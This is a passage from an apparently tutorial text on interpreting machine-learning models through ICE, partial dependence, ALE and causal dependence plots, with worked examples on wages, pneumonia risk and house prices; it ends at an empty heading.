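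REPID separates individual effects less cleanly on real data. Herbinger and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict which of 891 Titanic passengers survived. The overall curve for age falls until about 20 and then levels off. REPID divided the passengers mostly by sex, class and fare. The fall is steepest for men in the middle and lower classes, while for women who paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class, the predicted chance of survival is high at every age. However, the cuts removed only 64 per cent of the variation between individual curves, so the curves within each group still differ considerably.

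REPID handles one feature at a time and may divide the rows differently for each. Its successor, GADGET (Herbinger and colleagues, 2023), adds up the disagreement over several features before choosing a cut, to find one set of groups that suits them all. In a test with slopes of 3 and −3, GADGET made a single cut at −0.003, very close to the true switching point of zero, and removed about 99 per cent of the disagreement across the three features.

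### Problems that remain

ICE plots quickly become unreadable as the number of curves grows. With 17,379 bicycle records, the curves overlap and can hide an unusual group. Plotting a random sample, as Goldstein and colleagues did with 5,000 wines, helps but may miss a small group.

Inspecting an ICE plot for each of several hundred features is impractical, so analysts often want a number for ranking the features. One common choice is the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve, which is zero for a flat curve. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) instead average the standard deviations of the individual ICE curves. For $X_2$ in the simulation, every ICE curve has a slope of 5 or −5, so the score is about 2.9 instead of 0.

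They also use the spread of these scores across rows to measure interactions. In the simulation, that spread would be zero, because a rising line and a falling line of equal steepness get the same score. Palar and colleagues use a separate correlation measure for interactions that change the relationship itself, not just its size.

Crossing curves show that an interaction exists but don't identify the other feature. Analysts can colour the curves by a second feature, but they have to guess which one to try. In the Boston model, Goldstein and colleagues chose the number of rooms. Predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms than the median and to fall where they had fewer. Splitting algorithms search for the second feature automatically, but they can select the wrong one.

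In one of the GADGET experiments, $x_1$ interacted with $x_2$, while $x_3$ had no interaction but closely tracked $x_2$. GADGET made some cuts on $x_3$, and occasionally on a fourth feature that had no effect. Herbinger and colleagues reduce such errors with a check that loosely resembles the hidden-plot test. They shuffle the outcomes and retrain the model many times, then let GADGET cut only on features whose curves differ more from one another in the real model than in nearly all of the retrained ones. With this check, GADGET cut only on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

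All of these methods still query the model on combinations of values that the data doesn't contain. Only one point on each ICE curve corresponds to a real row, and Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking it with a dot. In one of their simulations, no row had positive values for both features, yet the random forest's curves rose smoothly through that empty region. The absence of dots there shows that no data supports this part of the curves. Britton found a group in the bicycle model with unusually low predicted rentals when the season was spring and the month was between July and December. He calls this combination impossible and suggests dropping one of the two features.

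These combinations can also mislead the splitting algorithms. Herbinger and colleagues proved in *REPID* that correlation between the plotted feature and the others does not enter the formula for choosing cuts. But the formula uses the model's predictions, which can be erratic where the model had no training data. The GADGET experiments included 30 neural networks trained on data in which the plotted feature and the switch had a correlation of 0.9. Working from ICE curves, GADGET made its first cut on the wrong feature in 30 per cent of these runs, but never at correlations of 0.7 or below. A version that used only small changes around each row's recorded value chose the right feature every time.

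## Age and job tenure in a wage model: features that move together

Partial dependence and ICE curves are hardest to trust when the plotted feature is strongly correlated with another. In *TWICE*, Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026) faced this problem when studying Portuguese wages, because older workers tend to have longer *tenure*, or time with their current employer.

The data come from administrative records for 2012 to 2019 and cover full-time workers aged 20 to 65 in private firms with at least five employees. The dataset has about 3.4 million rows, one per worker per year, for roughly 750,000 workers in 96,000 firms. The median age is 37 and the median tenure is 23 months, and a quarter of the rows have a tenure of 57 months or more. The model predicts the logarithm of the hourly wage, so raising a prediction by 0.1 raises the predicted wage by about 10 per cent. It is a sum of boosted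 trees that uses features of the worker, such as age, tenure and education, and of the firm, such as revenue and number of workers. In firms held out of training, it explained about 49 per cent of the variance in log wages, compared with just over 41 per cent for the best linear regression.

We compute the partial dependence at a tenure of ten years by writing 120 months into every row and leaving the ages unchanged. A 22-year-old then has a job that must have started at age 12. Using a model on combinations of feature values that are rare or absent in the data is called *extrapolation*. Bakirov and colleagues left the top and bottom tenths of the tenure range out of their plots, but this removes only extreme tenures. A tenure that is ordinary for a 50-year-old can still end up in the row of a 22-year-old.

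Bakirov and colleagues therefore also plotted *accumulated local effects* (ALE) for tenure, which add up the effects of small changes to each worker's own tenure. Their partial dependence curves are separate for each level of qualification and education. Predicted wages barely change with tenure for generic workers, rise more steeply for specialised workers, and rise quickly and then more slowly for managers. All the groups' curves dip briefly in the first year. The ALE curve, which covers all workers together, also dips in the first few months. It then rises steadily, especially after the first year, and is clearly above its average by five to ten years.

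The two methods agree on the general shape, but this is only a loose check because one set of curves is split by group and the other is not. It is also unclear how much the partial dependence curves extrapolate, because the appendix describes the usual average over all rows, while the main text describes setting the other features to typical values. The version in the main text would avoid 22-year-olds with ten years' tenure, since it would pair that tenure with the median age, which is an ordinary combination.

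Correlation can still cause problems when the curves agree. Bakirov and colleagues attribute the early dip to traineeships and temporary contracts, which pay less and are common among new hires. The features they list don't include contract type, so a short tenure partly stands in for a temporary contract in both curves.

### Four models that agree on every row

An extreme example shows how much extrapolation can matter. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and consider four models:

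- $f = x_1$
- $f = x_2$
- $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$
- $f = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)^2$

When both features have the same value, all four models return that value, so no holdout test can distinguish them on data where the features are always equal. But when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the models return 1, 0, 0.5 and 11.

The partial dependence on $x_1$ averages over all values of $x_2$, which has a mean of 1/2. For the first three models, this gives $x_1$, a flat line at 1/2, and $x_1/2 + 1/4$. For the fourth, we also need the mean of $x_2^2$, which is 1/3:

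$$PD(x_1) = x_1 + 10\left(x_1^2 - x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 10x_1^2 - 9x_1 + \tfrac{10}{3}$$

This curve starts at 3.33, falls to about 1.31 and rises again to 4.33. The entire curve lies above the model's predictions for real rows, which never exceed 1. The U shape comes from edited rows in which the two features differ.

A *marginal plot* avoids these rows by averaging predictions only over the rows that have a given value of $x_1$. Since $x_2 = x_1$ in all those rows, the marginal plot for each of the four models is the line $x_1$. That is wrong for the second model, which does not use $x_1$.

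Friedman rejected marginal plots for this reason when he introduced partial dependence. In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) says she knows of no scientific recommendation for marginal plots.

### Accumulated local effects

Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed ALE plots, in a paper published in its final form in 2020, to avoid both problems. An ALE plot uses the rows near each value of the feature, as a marginal plot does, but it averages changes in the prediction instead of the prediction itself. The calculation has five steps:

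1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For every row in an interval, compute the prediction with the feature at the upper end and at the lower end of the interval, leaving the other features unchanged, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
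5. Shift the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

Suppose one tenure interval runs from 48 to 60 months. We take only the workers whose tenure falls in that interval, predict each one's wage at 60 months and at 48 months, and average the differences. A 22-year-old in this group might have started at 17 or 18, so setting their tenure to either value creates a case that is at most slightly unusual.

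Before the final shift, the estimate is

$$\widehat{ALE}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \left[f(z_k, x_C^{(i)}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_C^{(i)})\right]$$

where interval $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contains $n_k$ rows, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. As the intervals shrink and the data grow, the estimate approaches a sum of average slopes. For a smooth function, this is

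$$ALE(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_S} \,\middle|\, x_S = z\right] dz$$

plus a constant. The whole curve needs only two predictions per row, however many intervals we choose. For a feature with unordered categories, such as a worker's region, someone has to choose an order first, because the method adds up changes from left to right.

In the four models, the slopes with respect to $x_1$ are 1, 0, 1/2 and $1 + 20(x_1 - x_2)$. The last slope equals 1 wherever $x_1 = x_2$. The table leaves out the final shift and starts each ALE curve at zero.

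| Model | Partial dependence on $x_1$ | Marginal plot | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $1/2$ | $x_1$ | $0$ |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | $x_1/2 + 1/4$ | $x_1$ | $x_1/2$ |
| $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)^2$ | $10x_1^2 - 9x_1 + 10/3$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

ALE removes the U shape from the fourth model and assigns no effect to $x_1$ in the second. With intervals of finite width, the U shape disappears only on average. For example, across the interval from 0.3 to 0.4, the fourth model's prediction rises by 0.16 for a row at 0.32 and by 0.04 for a row at 0.38. The average of 0.10 is correct, but either row alone would have given a poor estimate.

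ALE still gives different curves for the first three models, even though the data cannot distinguish them. The curves differ because a slope for $x_1$ depends on the function's values just outside the data, where $x_1$ changes and $x_2$ stays fixed. If a smooth model fits these rows perfectly, its slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ must add up to 1, because raising both features by a small amount must raise the prediction by the same amount. The learning algorithm determines how that total is divided between the two slopes.

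Age and tenure are correlated, but not perfectly. Many 45-year-olds have just changed jobs, and comparing them with long-serving workers of the same age gives the model some basis for separating the two features, which it lacks at 22.

### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied how common models behave in regions with little or no data. In one simulation, the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had no effect. The two features had a correlation of 0.9, so large values of one almost never occurred with small values of the other. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 random forests, each on 200 such points.

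The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$ where there was data, as they should, but they also depended on $x_2$ in the empty corners. For example, each tree assigns the input $x_1 = 0.9$, $x_2 = 0.1$ to a leaf containing training rows from one of the two neighbouring corners. In some trees, those rows have small values of both features, so the prediction is about 0.1. In others, both features are large and the prediction is about 0.9. If the trees are evenly divided, the forest returns about 0.5. Raising $x_2$ to 0.9 moves the input into a region with data and raises the prediction to about 0.9, so the ICE curve for $x_2$ rises although $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

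The average prediction of 100 neural networks was less distorted in the corners, but predictions varied far more from one network to the next there than near the data. An analyst normally has only one network, so the curve may rise or fall at the ends merely by chance.

Hooker and Mentch also tested *permutation importance*, which shuffles one column and measures how much worse the predictions become. Like partial dependence, it combines values from different rows. They used a linear formula with ten features, five of which had the same coefficient. When all the features were independent, permutation importance correctly ranked those five as equal for forests and neural networks. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked that pair above the other three for both kinds of model, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. For a linear regression trained on the same data,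 the ranking was right in both cases. Permutation importance is therefore misleading mainly when the features are correlated and a flexible model extrapolates badly, a combination that is very common.

A model can fit its training data well and still predict badly where there are no data. Grömping trained two random forests on 2,000 rows from a known formula with two features and a correlation of −0.9. The forests differed only in whether each split could use either feature or was limited to one picked at random. Both explained 95.3 per cent of the variance in the training data. She then compared their predictions with the true formula on a grid that included the empty corners. The mean squared error was 133 for the first forest and 336 for the second, against 0.044 for a linear model of the correct form.

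The second forest's partial dependence plot for $x_2$ was almost flat, although the correct curve rises steadily. Near each data point, the predictions rose with $x_2$, but at any given value of $x_2$ most of the ICE curves were not close to their own data points, and the falling parts of these curves cancelled the rise. The ALE curve, which used only the changes near the data, had about the right slope in the middle of the range but fell slightly at the ends.

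### When an ALE curve bends

Despite this result, Grömping prefers partial dependence in principle. Her objection concerns models with an interaction between correlated features, and it applies even when the model is exactly right. Her formula is

$$f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$$

where $x_1$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and $x_2$ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. For any single row, the prediction is a straight line in $x_2$ with a slope of $-0.5 + 0.1x_1$. The partial dependence is also a straight line, with a slope of −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 whatever the correlation. The slope of the ALE curve depends on the average $x_1$ among the rows near each value of $x_2$:

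| Correlation | ALE slope at $x_2 = 40$ | at $x_2 = 50$ | at $x_2 = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

With a correlation of −0.9, rows near $x_2 = 40$ have an average $x_1$ of 13.6, so the slope there is −0.5 + 1.36 = 0.86. Near $x_2 = 60$, the average $x_1$ is 6.4, and the slope falls to −0.5 + 0.64 = 0.14. The ALE curve therefore levels off in this first case. It steepens in the last case, although the model is the same and every individual curve is straight.

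According to Grömping, Apley and Zhu knew of this behaviour and defended it by arguing that nobody should expect a main effect to exclude an interaction with a correlated feature. She replies that marginal plots could be defended with the same argument. In her view, ALE handles slopes as badly as marginal plots handle predictions.

Her example does show how people can misread an ALE curve. Suppose an extra year with the same employer raises predicted wages more for young workers than for old ones. The ALE slope at one year's tenure comes largely from younger workers and the slope at fifteen years from older ones, so the curve levels off even if each worker's own curve is straight. Each short stretch correctly describes the workers it is based on, but the total rise from one year to fifteen combines changes for different people and may not match the predicted path of any of them.

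As a remedy, Grömping suggests dividing the rows into groups by the correlated feature and drawing a partial dependence curve for each group, using only the values of the plotted feature that occur in that group. She tried this on 392 cars with a random forest that predicted fuel economy. Engine displacement and horsepower were strongly correlated and interacted. As displacement increased, predicted fuel economy fell steeply among the least powerful cars but barely changed among the most powerful. For tenure, we could draw separate curves for workers in their twenties, thirties and forties, and end the curve for those in their twenties at about ten years of tenure. Some correlation remains within each group, so wide age bands would still produce a few impossible combinations of age and tenure.

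### True to the model or true to the data

Much of the disagreement over these plots is about whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data. An explanation that is true to the model shows how the predictions respond to a feature, even for inputs unlike any in the data, while one that is true to the data covers only relationships the data support. People who prefer the second kind regard the model's behaviour elsewhere as an accident of training.

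Grömping defends partial dependence mainly because it shows what a feature contributes to the model beyond the contributions of the other features. For her linear formula, it does this correctly whatever the correlation between features. An auditor has a practical reason to agree. If a wage model uses age and ignores tenure, a marginal plot would still show a strong effect of tenure, and the auditor would wrongly criticise the firm for using it. Regions without training data can also matter once a model is in use, since new people may combine features in ways the training data did not, or an applicant may enter a false value.

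Hooker and Mentch argue for evaluating models close to the data. They note that measuring the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes gender would give as much weight to pregnant men as to pregnant women. The model's predictions for pregnant men are of no use, and the data can't make them accurate. One alternative they recommend is to remove a feature, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. In a bicycle-rental model, temperature ranked high by permutation importance but low when they shuffled the temperature column and retrained the model, presumably because other features, such as the month, carry much of the same information.

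Retraining, however, measures a feature's importance in the data, and the result can be badly wrong about a particular model. In the example with $x_1 = x_2$, removing either feature and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because the other carries the same information. Both features would therefore have zero importance, even if the model in use is $f = x_1$, which depends entirely on the first.

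Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots average changes in the trained model's predictions, but the data determine where those changes are measured. ALE is therefore a sensible default for describing how a model behaves on realistic inputs. An auditor who suspects that the model behaves strangely on unusual inputs should use another method, because ALE is designed to leave those inputs out.

The choice matters most when someone uses a curve to support a claim about the world. Economists have long found that larger firms pay more. In the wage study, the partial dependence curves for firm size are flat or fall slightly. Bakirov and colleagues conclude that larger firms pay more because of their workers and other characteristics, such as higher productivity, not because of their size. To draw the curves, they changed the number of workers in every row and fixed revenue per worker at its median.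 According to the appendix, they left all other features, including total revenue, at their recorded values.

But total revenue is the number of workers multiplied by revenue per worker. After the edit, a row with the median revenue of about 6 million can have 23 workers and revenue per worker of 58,000, which multiply to only 1.3 million. Total revenue also still reflects the firm's original size, so the trees may predict as if a large firm were still large, which could explain some of the flatness. The curve correctly shows what the model does with the edited rows, but it is weak evidence about how firms pay. The study has ALE curves for tenure, revenue per worker and age, but not for firm size. An ALE curve for size would also break the equation, but only slightly in each row.

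### Four sources of error

A curve can also be wrong because the model learned from a limited sample, or because we averaged over a limited number of rows. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared computed PD and ALE curves with the curves of the true function that generated the data. They divided the expected squared error as follows:

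$$\text{error} = (\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}$$

- Model bias is the error that would remain in the curve after averaging over models trained on many different samples.
- Estimation bias is the average difference between the curve we compute for a model and that model's exact curve.
- Model variance arises because a new training sample produces a different model.
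- Estimation variance arises because different rows give different averages, even for the same model.

Partial dependence has no estimation bias when it is computed on holdout data. It may have one on training data, because the model was fitted to those rows. ALE can have an estimation bias on any data, because its intervals have a finite width and some may be empty.

The estimation variance of partial dependence at a given value is the variance of the ICE curves at that value divided by the number of rows. If we centre the curves first, only interactions contribute, because without them the centred curves coincide. For example, if the centred curves have a standard deviation of 2 at a given value, averaging 400 of them gives a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1. An ALE plot with 40 intervals would have only ten of those 400 rows in each interval. ALE therefore needs more data, although its estimation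 variance also depends only on interactions.

Heiß and colleagues tested these results on artificial data from three formulas, with samples of 1,250 and 10,000 rows. They trained two kinds of model, boosted trees and an additive model with smooth curves for single features and pairs. For each kind, they tuned one version well and deliberately overfitted another. They then computed partial dependence curves in three ways. In the first, they trained a model on all the rows and averaged over the same rows. In the second, they trained on 80 per cent of the rows and averaged over the other 20 per cent. In the third, they used cross-validation, training five models that each left out a different fifth of the rows, computing each model's curve on the fifth it left out, and averaging the five curves. They repeated everything 30 times with new data.

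One formula was $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features. The table gives the mean squared error of the curve for $x_1$ with well-tuned models and 1,250 rows.

| Curve and model | Training rows | Holdout rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, additive model with pairs | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| PD, boosted trees | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| ALE, additive model with pairs | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
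| ALE, boosted trees | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

The type of model affected partial dependence far more than the choice of rows did. On training rows, the error for the trees was about 55 times that of the additive model, probably because the additive model can represent the formula even in the empty corners and the trees cannot. A squared error of 0.28 means the curve was typically off by about 0.5, when the correct curve rises by roughly 4 over most of the data. The ALE curves for the same trees were much more accurate, though they estimate a different target. The true partial dependence is a straight line, while the true ALE curve bends for the reason Grömping describes.

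Some practitioners compute these curves on training data because there is more of it, while others prefer holdout data because they worry that the model has overfitted the training set. In these tests, any bias from using the training rows was too small to matter for partial dependence. For the tuned trees with 10,000 rows, the bias in the curve for $x_1$ was 0.414 on training rows, 0.420 on holdout rows and 0.422 with cross-validation.

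The smaller number of holdout rows mattered, particularly for ALE. In the table, the ALE error for the trees was almost three times as large on holdout rows as on training rows. The grid had 100 points, so 250 holdout rows left only two or three rows per interval, compared with about a dozen with all 1,250. In a separate test, Heiß and colleagues computed curves directly from the true functions, using between ten and a million rows. The partial dependence error fell roughly in proportion to the number of rows for a feature with an interaction, and was negligible at every sample size for a feature without one. The ALE error for a feature without interactions dropped sharply once there were as many rows as intervals.

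Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models. For overfitted trees with 1,250 rows, the variance of the partial dependence on $x_2$ was 0.226 on training rows, 0.242 on holdout rows and 0.129 with cross-validation, because averaging five models smooths out some of their individual quirks. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are generally safe for these plots, and that cross-validation is a good alternative when a model may have overfitted. Their tests used only a few features and two types of model. The training and holdout rows also always came from the same population, so the advice may not carry over to a model used on a new one.

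### Confidence intervals that account for refitting

A confidence interval for a partial dependence curve is easy to calculate from the standard error of the average, but it treats the model as fixed and so covers only the estimation variance. For overfitted trees on another of the formulas, with 1,250 rows, Heiß and colleagues measured a total variance of 0.0862 in the partial dependence on $x_1$, of which estimation variance made up only 0.0029. Over 96 per cent came from differences between the trained models, so such an interval would have been much too narrow.

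To include those differences, we train the model $M$ times on different samples, compute a curve each time, and measure how much the curves vary at each point:

$$\widehat{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\widehat{PD}_m(x) - \overline{PD}(x)\right)^2$$

Here $\overline{PD}(x)$ is the average of the $M$ curves at $x$. Molnar, Freiesleben and co-authors used this estimator in a 2023 paper on confidence intervals for partial dependence. Suppose five models, trained on separate samples, give log wages of 2.10, 2.14, 2.08, 2.12 and 2.16 at five years' tenure. The mean is 2.12, the variance is 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.032. With five values, a 95 per cent interval for the average curve at that point is 2.12 ± 2.78 × 0.032/√5, or 2.12 ± 0.04.

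Most analysts have only one dataset, so they must train the models on overlapping parts of it. The models then resemble one another more than models trained on separate samples would, and the interval is too narrow unless the calculation corrects for the overlap. In the wage study, Bakirov and colleagues trained 25 models, each without a fifth of the workers and a fifth of the firms, and averaged their partial dependence curves. Averaging should reduce model variance in the same way as cross-validation. The spread of the 25 curves could also provide a rough interval, but each model used about 64 per cent of the data, so any two shared many rows.

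Intervals of this kind don't include model bias. If all the models extrapolate in the same way, their curves can agree closely and all be wrong. A narrow interval around the tenure curve would be no evidence that the predictions for 22-year-olds with ten years' service are accurate, because none of the 25 training sets contains such a worker.

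## Asthma and pneumonia: a correct curve with a wrong causal reading

A curve can describe both the model and the data accurately and still be a dangerous guide to action. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods tested produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a newer kind of model and found the same pattern.

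Their data covers 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86 per cent) died. The 46 features include age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The core of their model is a *generalised additive model*, which has a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is called the *log odds*. They then added terms for ten pairs of features, bringing the total to 56. To test the model, they measured how often it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On 4,352 holdout patients the figure was 85.7 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for a random forest.

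In an additive model, the partial dependence of the log odds on a feature is that feature's term plus a constant. Caruana and colleagues shifted each term so that it averages zero over the training patients, so a plot of the asthma term is a centred partial dependence plot. If asthma also appears in one of the model's ten pairwise terms, its partial dependence includes the average of that term. The equality holds only for log odds, because averaging probabilities gives a curve with a slightly different shape.

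The asthma term lowers the predicted risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. In his slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from knowledge of how hospitals work, and nobody could test it on this data because none of the 46 features records intensive care.

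### Accurate under existing care

As an invented example, suppose intensive care prevents three quarters of deaths, and hospitals give it to every patient with asthma and to a random 10 per cent of the others.

| | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate without intensive care | 8% | 16% |
| Death rate with intensive care | 2% | 4% |
| Share who receive intensive care | 10% | 100% |
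| Death rate in the records | 7.4% | 4% |

The 7.4 per cent is a weighted average, 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2. If these records have no column for intensive care, a model trained on them correctly learns a risk of 7.4 per cent for patients without asthma and 4 per cent for patients with it, even though asthma doubles the risk among patients who receive the same care. In log odds, the two risks are −2.53 and −3.18, so the asthma term lowers the score by 0.65.

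These predictions correctly estimate how many patients will die if care stays the same. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the real pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Holdout data cannot reveal the problem, because the holdout patients received the same care as the training patients.

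Suppose a hospital uses the model to choose whom to send home. It starts with the patients at lowest predicted risk, many of whom have asthma. Of every 1,000 patients with asthma, 40 die under the existing policy, but 160 would die without intensive care. The prediction of 4 per cent was accurate only while these patients received intensive care, which they will not get at home.

### When partial dependence equals a causal effect

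Padmanabhan and colleagues warn clinical researchers that partial dependence plots show association, not causation. This is a sound default, but Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, identify conditions under which a plot does show a causal effect.

They write $E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ for the average outcome if someone intervened and set a feature to $x_S$ for everyone. In 1993, Judea Pearl showed how to calculate this from ordinary records when certain conditions hold. His formula, called *back-door adjustment*, is

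$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int E[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C]\, dP(x_C)$$

A good prediction function returns roughly the average outcome for rows with the given feature values, so $f(x_S, x_C)$ can replace the expression inside the integral. The right-hand side then becomes $E_{X_C}[f(x_S, X_C)]$, which is the partial dependence of $f$ on $x_S$. For the plot to show the causal effect, three things must be true:

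1. The model is accurate wherever the calculation uses it, including on the edited rows.
2. None of the other features is a consequence of the plotted feature.
3. The other features block every *back-door path*. This is a chain of causal arrows, pointing in either direction, that connects the plotted feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the plotted feature.

Most back-door paths run through a common cause. For example, doctors may send sicker patients to intensive care, and sicker patients are also more likely to die. In the table, the patients without asthma who received intensive care were no sicker than the rest. Suppose instead that doctors send the sickest tenth to intensive care. Without it, 44 per cent of that tenth would die, compared with 4 per cent of the other nine tenths, so the average would still be 8 per cent. Intensive care cuts the death rate of the sickest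 tenth to 11 per cent.

For patients without asthma, a model that includes intensive care but not severity as a feature predicts a death rate of 11 per cent with intensive care and 4 per cent without it. The plot rises, as if intensive care increased the risk of death, although it prevents three quarters of the deaths that would otherwise occur among those who receive it. Including severity as a feature would block the confounding path. But if doctors give intensive care to all of the sickest patients and nobody else, the records contain no equally sick patients who went without it, so the model has to extrapolate to predict their risk.

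Holdout data can test the first condition, at least for combinations of features that occur. The other two are assumptions about the world, and no plot can check them. If nobody received intensive care and asthma really did protect people, the death rates could still be 4 per cent for patients with asthma and 7.4 per cent for the others. The records of asthma and death would be identical to those in the table, so training on them would produce the same model and the same plots.

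The second condition helps to separate two causal claims about asthma. Intensive care is a consequence of asthma, because hospitals admit patients to it based on their history. If the model has no column for intensive care, and asthma shares no causes with death, the fall from 7.4 to 4 per cent is a real causal effect, the *total effect* of asthma, which includes the hospital's response. The wrong reading is that asthma would also lower the risk of a patient whom the hospital sent home.

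Adding a column for intensive care changes what the plot measures, because partial dependence then leaves each patient's care as it was. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, so that 19 per cent of all patients receive intensive care. A model that predicted all four death rates correctly would have a partial dependence of 0.81 × 8 + 0.19 × 2 = 6.9 per cent without asthma and 0.81 × 16 + 0.19 × 4 = 13.7 per cent with it, so the curve would now rise. However, the records contain no asthma patient who went without intensive care, so a model trained on them would have to estimate the 16 per cent by extrapolation. An additive model would estimate about 15 per cent, but it would come this close only because treatment works equally well in both groups in this invented example.

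Zhao and Hastie tried a causal reading of plots relating air pollution to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that pollution does not affect any of the other features, such as crime and distance from the city centre, and that those features block all back-door paths. The plots for three kinds of model were mostly flat until pollution reached a fairly high level, where predicted prices dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a common cause that the features do not fully capture.

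Houses further from the main employment centres cost more in the raw data, yet the individual curves for distance mostly fall. Districts near the centres may have more crime, which lowers prices, and the curves hold crime fixed. Zhao and Hastie conclude that people pay more to live close to work when everything else is equal, although the raw trend is a better guide to the total effect of distance.

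Zhao and Hastie also studied 39,797 online news articles. They assumed that an article's title did not affect its other features, because editors usually settle the title late. Articles with strongly positive or negative titles had up to 30 per cent more shares in the raw data, but no more than 10 per cent more in the partial dependence plot. Zhao and Hastie recommend treating such results as hypotheses to test in a randomised experiment or a careful observational study.

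### Letting the other features respond

When other features are consequences of the plotted one, we may want them to change along with it. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, proposed a plot that does this. The user must supply an *explanatory causal model*, which specifies which features affect which others and by what equations. The calculation is then:

1. Set the plotted feature to a grid value in one row.
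2. Use the causal model to work out how the row's other features would change in response.
3. Run the prediction function on the resulting row.
4. Repeat this for all rows and grid values, and average the predictions at each grid value.

Their main example concerns parental income $P$, school funding $F$ and graduates' starting salary $S$, in artificial units:

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}$$

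Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly, so that $f = F - P^2$, and take a row with $P = 0.5$ and $F = 0.35$. Its prediction is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. For an ICE curve, we raise $P$ to 1 and leave $F$ at 0.35, so the prediction falls to 0.35 − 1 = −0.65. For a causal dependence plot, we also change funding. The funding equation gives 0.25 at an income of 0.5, so this row's funding is 0.10 above that value. At an income of 1, the equation gives 2, so we add the same 0.10 to set funding to 2.10, and the prediction rises to 2.10 − 1 = 1.10.

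A *total dependence plot* lets the other variables respond when one is changed. In the invented hospital, the total dependence of a model that correctly predicted all four death rates would fall from 7.4 per cent without asthma to 4 per cent with it, because giving every patient asthma would also send every patient to intensive care. The partial dependence of the same model rises from 6.9 to 13.7 per cent. Both curves are correct, and a reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for the other.

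Loftus and colleagues also proved that a partial dependence plot always shows the *natural direct* dependence of the prediction on a feature, which is the dependence that remains when every consequence of the feature keeps its recorded value. This result requires none of the back-door conditions, but it applies only to the model's output. When they trained a random forest on the salary data, its partial dependence curve for income sloped upward, although the direct effect of income in the equation is negative. Income and funding are closely related in the data, so the forest had few rows from which to learn their separate effects.

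The two kinds of plot can disagree on real data too. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on protein measurements from human cells, using a causal diagram from earlier biological research. As the level of one protein, PKA, increased, the partial dependence and ALE curves for another protein fell, while the total dependence curve rose. A biologist planning to raise PKA in living cells would need the total dependence curve, since other proteins would respond to the change.

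A causal dependence plot can mislead if the causal model behind it has a wrong arrow or equation. The causal model does not have to include the outcome or any features that the plotted one does not affect. For a user who is unsure whether income affects school funding, Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the plot under both assumptions and showing the range between them. An auditor can also plot a variable that the prediction function does not use, such as ethnicity, if the causal model includes its effects on the features that the function does use.

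*FADO* (2026) tries to avoid needing a hand-made causal model. It trains a neural network on artificial tables whose causal effects are known, then uses the network to estimate from a real table how much the outcome would change if someone changed a feature. The method still needs assumptions, because the two worlds with identical hospital records would get the same estimate. Which world that estimate fits better depends on the kinds of artificial tables used in training.

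### A steep curve for an unrelated feature

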